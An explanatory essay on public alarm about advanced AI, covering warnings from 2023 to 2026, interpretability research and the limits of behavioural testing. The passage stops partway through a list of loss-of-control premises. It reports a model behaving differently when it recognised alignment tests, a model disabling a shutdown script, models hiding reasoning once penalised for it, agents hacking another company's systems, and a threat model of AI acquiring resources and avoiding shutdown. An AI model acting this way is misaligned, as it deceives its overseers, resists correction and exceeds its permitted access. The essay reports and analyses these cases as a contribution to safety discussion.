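# Should the Public Be Alarmed About Advanced AI?

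## What alarm about advanced AI means and how it became a public question

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence believe it could cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. They have warned of this in open letters, essays and resignation notes since at least 2023. Most people outside the industry paid little attention until September 2026, when a young researcher's resignation post drew more than 150 million views within days and the heads of the largest AI companies called for slower development. Whether the public ought to be alarmed is now a political question, and people who argue about it often mean different things by "alarm".

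Alarm is the belief that a danger is serious and near enough to need a response now, together with fear and a readiness to act. The three usually occur together, but a person can declare the belief long before feeling the fear. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, signed a public statement about extinction risk in 2023. Three years later, Semafor reported, he told a podcast that a case in which an AI system escaped confinement and hacked another company was "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally".

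Each part can also be too strong or too weak on its own. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, describes a mainstream that for years dismissed the whole danger as fantasy, which is too little belief if the danger is real. Belief can also be too strong. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, warned of serious risks but also against "doomerism", which for him includes the conviction that doom is inevitable. He calls that conviction false and self-fulfilling, presumably because a person certain of disaster has no reason to try to prevent it. And people can be afraid without knowing what to do about it. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that the latest doomsday post had left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next".

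"Should the public be alarmed?" combines several questions. The first is how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how soon it could happen. The others are how much fear helps anyone and what to do. Someone can believe the danger is serious and still think that frightening people is useless, or that the popular remedies would make things worse.

### The basic terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from an enormous set of numbers. A training process, rather than an engineer, sets these numbers by adjusting them repeatedly until the program does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. A chatbot is a model that answers messages. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and given a goal. It takes a step and uses the result to pick the next one, sometimes for hours without human involvement. When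 a chatbot goes wrong, the immediate result is a bad answer, but an agent that goes wrong may already have done something to a real computer system.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and a system that does not is misaligned. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) divides the problem in two. Goal alignment is whether the AI tries to accomplish the task in front of it. Value alignment is whether it holds to sound principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is new, even if it believes no human is watching. He thinks value alignment matters most in the long run.

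Two kinds of danger recur in the warnings. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool; the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, gives engineered pandemics and mass surveillance as examples. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, which may then do things nobody wants. Pachocki expects the two to become harder to distinguish, because a capable agent trained to do harm may go further than its operator intended.

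Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Recursive self-improvement is AI building its own more capable successors, so that progress accelerates. This is already partly happening. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival and the maker of the Claude models, said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase as of May, according to The Irish Times (2026). But OpenAI said in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and that people still set the research priorities, according to Fortune (2026).

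Finally, p(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. This definition covers more than one outcome, and Lambert (2026) complains in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that people who talk about existential risk mean very different things by it. Two people with the same p(doom) may therefore be worried about different events.

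### Public warnings, 2023 to summer 2026

The first warning of this period to reach a wide audience came in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed. The companies did not pause, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still regards the letter as premature. He argues that models of that era could not act as coherent agents, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

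In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks. The same month the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. Techyes' *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against 'risk of extinction'* reports that the organisers kept the text to 22 words to avoid disagreement among the signatories. The short text didn't include any specific measures, so a chief executive could sign it and go on building AI as before.

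The warnings of 2025 demanded more than the earlier request for a six-month pause. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that any group that builds superintelligence with anything like present methods will lose control of it and everyone will die, so governments must stop all such projects. In October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

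In 2026 more of the warnings came from inside the AI companies. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February, writing that "the world is in peril". In June Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause development if AI began to improve itself faster than society could manage. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote that summer that he was surprised the discussion was "so filled with doom".

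### The week of 8 September 2026

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it promoted as a generational leap. Three days later the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published "An Alien Mind". He expected progress to continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement, and he was concerned that "no one is prepared for the consequences". He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the industry had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

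Pachocki's essay is a strange alarm call, because he also explains why OpenAI is steering its research towards recursive self-improvement. He sees no other way to stay at the frontier, and he adds that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against other AI. He gives no probabilities and never mentions extinction.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, was blunter when he announced on X on Tuesday 8 September that he had resigned from Anthropic, after three years of work there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reproduced a further post in which he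 said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and "express fear privately".

Coxon's best-known claim is about what other people believe, and he gave no probability for it. He narrowed the rest of his accusation the next day in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He had spent only four months at the company and left two months before his shares there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. On CNN that Wednesday, according to Zeteo, he said that he was scared of AI that could "make itself more intelligent", not of today's models.

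Evan Hubinger's reply may have mattered as much as the resignation. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic and was not leaving. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His own estimate, which was not the company's, was a chance of more than 10 per cent within the next decade. That runs to about 2036, whereas Coxon's deadline was around 2030. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport finds the replies more shocking than the resignation, since former employees had made such claims before. But Newton notes that Hubinger had been giving similar warnings for years, including in a 2022 talk.

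The two men agree about the danger, but one left and the other stayed to work on the problem. Sharing a belief about the danger does not settle what each person should do, even when they have the same employer and much the same information.

Politicians responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, was already promoting a bill to ban superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had opposed a pause on the day of Coxon's post. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that he said "We can't pause" because China would not.

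On Saturday 12 September the chief executives joined in. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be grave, but far less so than extinction. Altman and Musk agreed within hours, and so did Hassabis, according to Isaac (2026), in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Others saw self-interest. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who read the essay as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that President Trump spoke of "very negative forces" raising exaggerated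 concerns.

### Why this resignation spread

Coxon's opening post had 159 million views by Newton's count of 10 September, and Hubinger's reply had 41 million. For earlier departures, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma about 1 million in his first 48 hours. Coxon's post had roughly 26 times as many views as Leike's. Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, writes that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, which is probably too strong because one user can account for several views.

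Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, compares earlier warnings about AI risk to matches struck on damp ground, which smouldered inside a small community for years and went out. He says the ground dried during 2026, and points to the summer's incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, a mathematical breakthrough on the equations of fluid flow. Once more people outside the industry began to suspect that AI was their business too, he writes, "fear sells".

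Lambert also acknowledges some ordinary publicity work. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and Lambert suspects that he asked advocacy groups to amplify it. An interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast the same day. Lambert does not think this was a conspiracy, mainly because nobody involved seems to have expected anything on this scale.

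Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, which had given many Americans a grievance against the industry before they heard of superintelligence. The dates only partly support this explanation. He places the turn in opinion in February and March 2026, but Sharma's resignation at almost exactly that time drew a comparatively tiny audience, so the backlash was probably not enough by itself. The hacking incident and the mathematics came later, which favours Lambert's explanation, although we can't really distinguish between the two from a single outbreak of alarm.

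Lichtenberg also refers to the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems increasingly plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the 159 million views are not evidence that Coxon is right or wrong.

### What a case for alarm has to establish

The case for alarm has to come from an argument, then, and the argument has five steps.

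1. Nobody understands advanced AI systems well enough to rule out dangerous behaviour in advance.
2. There is a route from such behaviour, or from people's use of such systems, to a catastrophe.
3. The probability that events take that route, within a period that matters to people now alive, is more than negligible.
4. That probability is high enough to justify acting, given what action would cost.
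5. Some available response would actually reduce the danger.

Arguments about loss of control depend more on ignorance of how models work than arguments about misuse do, because a perfectly understood and obedient model could still help someone make a pathogen.

People who reject alarm tend to dispute different steps in the argument for it. Lambert doubts that self-improvement leads where the researchers think it does, and he considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he thinks AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure are a fair subject for worry. Bessent objects only to the fifth step. If China would carry on regardless, an American pause might achieve nothing or do harm, even if Hubinger's 10 per cent were correct. Someone who accepted both Hubinger's number and Bessent's reply would have good reason to be afraid but no obvious way to act on that fear.

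## How little is known about what happens inside AI models

Few researchers dispute the first step in the case for alarm, which is that nobody understands advanced AI systems well enough to rule out dangerous behaviour. But researchers disagree, sometimes sharply, about how much of a model remains unexplained and whether anyone can explain enough of it before models become far more powerful.

### How developers train a model

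Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of text, which they cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). They give the model a passage, and it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The prediction is scored by its loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If that probability was 0.25, the loss is about 1.39, and if it was 0.5, the loss is about 0.69. A lower loss is better, and a perfect prediction would score zero.

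The numbers that make up the model, called weights, start out random, so the early predictions are worthless. After each batch of text, the training program calculates a slope for every weight, which is how much the loss would change if that one weight increased slightly. It then adjusts each weight by a small amount, in proportion to its slope, in the direction that lowers the loss. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized Chinese model that researchers often study because its weights are public, has about 32 billion of them.

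Later stages turn the predictor into an assistant or an agent. The model first learns to imitate examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. No one ever writes the procedure that the model uses to answer a question. The grader usually sees only the model's output, so two internal procedures that produced the same outputs in training would get the same score, even if one made the model honest and the other made it honest only when someone was likely to check.

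Developers still know a good deal about their models. They chose the architecture, meaning the layers and the calculations each layer performs, and the objective, which is the score that training improves. They also gathered the data, though nobody could read all of it. They can look up any weight and replay every multiplication behind an answer, but they usually can't say why the model gave that answer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote in April 2025 that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it chooses certain words over others, or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He cites Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of this research, who likes to say that AI systems are grown more than they are built. Developers set the conditions for training but don't decide every detail of the model that results.

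Amodei wrote that outsiders who find this alarming "are right to be concerned". Developers who cannot see why a model acts as it does cannot predict misaligned behaviour, so they struggle to rule it out. Misuse is also harder to prevent, because people can discover a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) only by stumbling on one that works. Chief executives rarely write this about their own products, but Amodei also had something to gain, since Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups and hoped that explainable models would give it a commercial advantage.

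### Neurons, features and superposition

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the computations inside it. The obvious place to start is the neuron, a small unit that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is called the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is high. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found neurons in image-recognition networks that fired in response to recognisable things. One of them, a car detector, fired when wheel detectors were active in the lower part of the object and other visual signals also fitted a car, which is roughly how a person might explain recognising one.

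Researchers had less success with language models. Most of the neurons in these models seemed to fire for unrelated words and ideas, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of 307,000 neurons (1.7 per cent).

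The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a pattern inside a model that stands for something recognisable, such as a topic, a shape or a tone. Researchers usually picture it as a direction. If a layer had only two neurons, its state at any moment would be a point on a plane, with each neuron's activation as one coordinate, and a feature would be a direction on that plane. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that directions are a natural guess because a network consists largely of multiplications and additions, which can combine simple directions from one layer into more abstract ones in the next.

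Two neurons can hold two features at right angles without any interference. If the network needs to store three features, A, B and C, it can space their directions 120 degrees apart, with A pointing to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). To read how strongly a feature is present, the network multiplies each neuron's value by the matching coordinate of the feature's direction and adds the two products. For any two of these directions, the result is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5. So when A alone is present at strength 1, the reading for A is correctly 1, but B and C each read −0.5 instead of 0, an error called interference. Many networks can easily remove this error because their neurons turn negative values into zero.

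| Features present, at strength 1 | Point on the plane | Raw readings for A, B, C | Readings with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present, the network detects both, but at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out and the network detects none. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. If each occurs independently in 1 per cent of texts, a text containing A has about a 2 per cent chance of also containing B or C. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for vast numbers of directions that are almost at right angles, with far less interference than 0.5 between any two.

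This is a problem for researchers who study single neurons. In the example, the first neuron responds to all three features, while the second doesn't respond to A and takes opposite values for B and C. Neither neuron corresponds to a single feature, even though the features are distinct.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

To recover the features, researchers train a second, simpler network on the activations of the first. This is a sparse autoencoder. It takes a list of activations x and converts it into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁ to fₘ, none of them negative. From these it tries to rebuild the original activations, and the rebuilt version is x̂. Training minimises the loss

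L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The squared term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The sum penalizes the autoencoder for using features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This penalty pushes the autoencoder to represent each set of activations with a few strongly active features.

The three-feature example shows why this can work. When B is present, an autoencoder that has learned B's direction needs one feature at strength 1, so its penalty is λ. One that has learned only the horizontal and vertical directions needs two features, at strengths 0.5 and 0.87, so its penalty is 1.37λ. The penalty therefore favours the true directions. It also makes the strengths a little too low, because reducing them slightly lowers the loss. With λ at 0.1, the loss is lowest when B's strength is 0.95.

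In 2023 Anthropic tried this on a small model with a layer of 512 neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an account for lay readers, describes autoencoders with about 2,000 to 100,000 features. Many of these features meant one specific thing, and number 2,663 stood for God. Amodei reports that by 2025 the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for music that expresses discontent. When researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is decent evidence that the feature affects what the model does and isn't just a meaning people have read into it.

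Sparse autoencoders have also helped with image networks. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that they revealed curve detectors that had not shown up in any individual neuron of a well-studied vision model, filling gaps in the known set.

But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most about 3 per cent. The reconstruction also loses a lot. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) pointed out that when researchers replace a layer's real activations with the reconstructed ones, the language model usually predicts only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that this seemed true, though it is difficult to convert prediction error into an equivalent amount of computing power. What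 the autoencoder leaves out evidently affects the model's predictions, and it could include a dangerous tendency.

A list of features also doesn't explain how the model uses them, so researchers trace circuits, which are groups of features that act on one another in sequence. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" activates "Austin". Researchers have also used circuits to show a model planning its rhymes ahead when it writes poetry. By April 2025 they had traced only a small number of circuits, largely by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) argues in *Slouching Towards Interpretability* that the field still lacks a clear account of what makes something a circuit.

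Amodei was still optimistic. He wanted a test like an MRI scan for AI that would have a high probability of finding a tendency to lie or seek power, and he would "bet strongly" on getting there within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer-term goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei worried that even this might be too late, because he thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

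### Google DeepMind settles for partial understanding

Eight months later, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the Google DeepMind team, one of the largest in the field, had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team would instead work on specific safety problems and use whatever method solved them.

The reasons came partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, on which it had spent much of 2024. It had judged its progress by how well they rebuilt activations with few features, but in hindsight it couldn't say what a better score was good for. It learned more when it tried the method on practical tasks. For instance, it had predicted that a detector built from a few interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Attempts to make a model forget something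 also went badly. Autoencoders were better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

Nanda had been moving toward this view for some time. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying in July 2025 that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out". He saw no realistic prospect of the robust guarantees that some people want. But the summary by Wiblin, who interviewed him, says that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time should help people muddle through if they combine it with other safeguards.

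Nanda and colleagues accept that more ambitious work might succeed with time and investment, and they don't want everyone to abandon it. Some critics think this will happen anyway. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once researchers have to beat simpler methods on a measurable task, only work that improves scores will survive, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. Both sides can be right. A team that expects very powerful AI within a few years has good reason to prefer tools that work now, but those tools were never meant to provide the broad assurance that Amodei's scan would give.

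### Are neural networks "already clean"?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, directly challenged the pessimism about fully understanding AI models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons make sense after all. Earlier, at OpenAI, he had helped produce the evidence he now rejects, and he says it convinced him at the time.

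As part of his argument, Cammarata reinterprets the most famous polysemantic neuron, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars in the image network InceptionV1. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports his new view that the neuron detects a V shape found in both. In 2019 he and Olah had also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, apparently stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit with the same structure.

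He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that are now standard. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. In the new version, which had the same size and training data, he reports that 99 to 100 per cent were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds. Superposition would suggest that small networks combine unrelated things in the same neuron, but he found that these did not.

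The evidence for language models is more preliminary. A neuron in these models can take strongly positive or negative values, and Cammarata treats the two ends as separate "poles". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. When a pole seems to respond to unrelated things, the way it developed often explains why. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

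He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. He included an overall figure mainly because early reviewers felt lost without it.

In a companion paper of 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how interpretable the neurons in another Qwen model are. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations each time the model ran, its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent, so the model seems to rely mostly on a few strong activations. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron studied. Given only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable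 damage caused by removing that neuron. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which suggests the descriptions capture more than a list of past examples.

These tests strengthen Cammarata's essay, but they are fairly lenient. It is easier to tell a passage about Colorado from random text than from a passage about Utah. The 73 per cent figure applies to one neuron at a time, and only when it fires strongly. Small errors across thousands of neurons might add up. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

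Other researchers' replies were mixed. Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University said Cammarata's post amounted to little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies alignment theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of top-tier models and that the post gave the public an unrealistic impression.

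Cammarata says he can name a main job for about 90 per cent of neuron poles, while Hilton says the field understands less than a ten-thousandth of what goes on. They can both be right, because Cammarata is counting parts that have a describable role and Hilton is talking about how much of the whole computation anyone can explain. Someone who knew the job titles of 90 per cent of a large bank's employees would still not know why the bank had turned down a particular loan, let alone what it would do in a crisis.

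A rough calculation shows how far apart the two measures can be. If each of 10,000 neurons in one layer can influence each of 10,000 further on, there are 100 million possible influences between them. Someone who had described what every neuron in the first layer does, but traced none of the influences, would have one description for every 10,000 influences, or 0.01 per cent. The match with Hilton's figure is a coincidence of the round numbers, and he presumably reached his in another way. His percentage is hard to take literally in any case, since there is no agreed unit for "inner workings", and is best read as a statement that the explained part is tiny.

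Cammarata's 90 per cent should also be compared cautiously with the 1.7 per cent from 2023, because the two figures measure different things in different models. The older figure is the share of neurons for which an explanation accounted for more than half of the activity, while the newer one is the share whose activations have one main function. Some of the improvement over those three years must come from better tools and better models, and some from the easier test.

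Cammarata has since said that some readers took his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This financial interest is a reason to want independent replication, which is possible because Cammarata used public models. As testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, it is unknown whether the results carry over to the unpublished architectures of the leading companies.

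If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a network directly, without first training a second one to untangle it, and the field could move much faster. Researchers would still have to work out from what the neurons do whether a model is trustworthy.

### The pace of progress in 2026

Amodei described a race between interpretability and the intelligence of models, and his company, Anthropic, has since warned that AI progress may be about to speed up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #193*, a weekly newsletter on AI, that by early November 2026 Anthropic had amended the filing for its stock-market flotation to warn investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so this is weaker than a forecast, but they don't usually describe something as possibly imminent for no reason.

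Later that month Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. People could trust the proof without understanding how Claude found it, because the checker deals only with the proof. There is no comparable way to check whether a model will behave well in future situations that nobody has thought of.

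Faster AI also speeds up interpretability, which is the best reason for hope about the race. Tigges and colleagues had agents run the experiments and write the descriptions, work that would take people far too long across a whole model. But people must then rely on one set of AI systems to explain another, and they may not be able to follow the explanations. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes an experiment in which Been Kim of Google DeepMind tried to teach chess grandmasters, who were among the best players in the world, concepts taken from AlphaZero, a program that only plays board games. The grandmasters got better at solving the experiment's puzzles and seemed to grasp some of the ideas, but even with such expert players and so narrow a system, it was hard to judge how completely they understood them.

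### Why tests of behaviour fill only part of the gap

Developers can observe what a model does even when they cannot tell why it does it. Companies run models through thousands of test situations before release, and these tests find real faults. They can also provide good evidence that a simple risk is small. If a model does nothing harmful in 10,000 independent trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its rate of harm is below about 0.03 per cent. But this holds only if the trials resemble the situations in which the model is later used and the model behaves the same way in both.

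Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, undermines that second condition because it can change how the model behaves. The clearest measured case is from 2025, when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent. According to Nanda and colleagues, the tests had gone wrong because the model had become much better at recognising them and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass.

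Anthropic's interpretability researchers located a direction in Sonnet 4.5's activations that corresponded to awareness of being evaluated, and subtracted it while the model worked. A common way to find such a direction is to average the activations on texts that contain an idea, do the same for texts that don't, and take the difference. With the direction subtracted, the model misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases. The subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness, so the rate might have been higher if it had not suspected a test at all. But changing the activations may also have caused some of the misbehaviour, which would have inflated the rate.

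This case is encouraging for interpretability because researchers caught the problem without a full account of the model. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses it to argue for simple tools, since plain subtraction worked better than more elaborate methods. But the case is bad news for testing, because the test results alone had looked perfect. Researchers investigated further because the results were better than expected, and a model that recognised its tests and failed a plausible few of them might not have attracted the same attention. Sonnet 4.5 is also more than a year old, and more capable models have probably become harder to fool.

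If a model can recognise tests and acts differently in them, passing them cannot establish that it would not deceive. Amodei compares such testing to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. One might learn something from the way he answers, but nobody would rely on it. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026), an amateur researcher's essay, concludes that no number of passes from such a model proves anything. That goes a little too far, because a pass can still show that the model doesn't cause harm by accident, and a failed test is still informative.

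Another option, which can be surprisingly effective, is to read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The behaviour looked like self-preservation, but the chain of thought suggested that the model was confused because it could not both finish its mathematics task and comply. When the researchers made clear that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. However, the chain of thought may stop reflecting the model's real reasons. Henry cites OpenAI research which found that penalising a model for bad thoughts in its chain of thought teaches it to hide them.

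### Do people need to understand what they rely on?

It isn't obvious why people should be frightened by how little is known about AI, since they live comfortably with so much other ignorance. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and scientists still argue about how the drugs remove consciousness. Passengers board aeroplanes even though nobody can explain in detail how a pilot's brain lands one.

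At a university event in November 2026, a physicist asked the audience who fully understands how modern AI works, and the answer was no one. Henry agrees, but notes that no one fully understands brains either. Scientists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s, and they still dispute what the wiring does. He also thinks the term "black box" confuses being unable to look inside a model with not yet fully understanding what is there. Anyone who has a model's weights can look inside. Researchers can switch off one direction in its activations and see what changes, which they cannot do nearly as cleanly with a living brain.

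Amodei calls the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". His footnote makes this sound less dramatic by listing other things that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies, snowflakes and human brain development. But most of his examples are natural or developed without a designer, while his claim is about technology, and engineers can generally explain why a bridge stands up. Anaesthetics are perhaps the best counterexample, since people make and sell them without fully understanding how they work.

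People trust anaesthetics, which are also not fully understood, because of their record. Doctors have given them to enormous numbers of patients, the molecule is the same every time, and it works the same way in a clinical trial as outside one. If a drug turns out to be dangerous, the harm is limited to the patients who receive it, and doctors can stop using it. An AI model has a much shorter record, and within months developers replace it with one that can do things the old one could not. Even that short record is less reliable because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested and may behave differently.

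Trust in other people has a different basis from trust in AI models. People share a biology and a roughly similar upbringing, so they have some idea of what others want, and institutions have had thousands of years to learn how people cheat. Even so, banks have auditors, and no single pilot has access to every aeroplane. All copies of an AI model have the same weights, so they share the same faults, and they may be working in millions of places at once.

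None of this shows that AI models are dangerous, and ignorance of how they work also makes it harder to show that they are. Amodei wrote in 2025, before the incidents of the following year, that researchers could not catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts, so they had only vague theoretical arguments that training might produce deceit or a desire for power. He could sympathise both with people who found those arguments compelling and with people who found them laughable.

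## The arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

Not knowing how a system works is not, by itself, a reason to expect a disaster. Stated fairly compactly, the argument that people could lose control of advanced AI needs five more premises, most of which concern systems that nobody has built yet.

1. Companies or governments build AI systems much more capable than today's.
2. Training gives at least one of these systems an aim that nobody chose.
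3. Nobody detects the aim and corrects it in time.
4. The system can serve its aim better by acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, and it acts accordingly.
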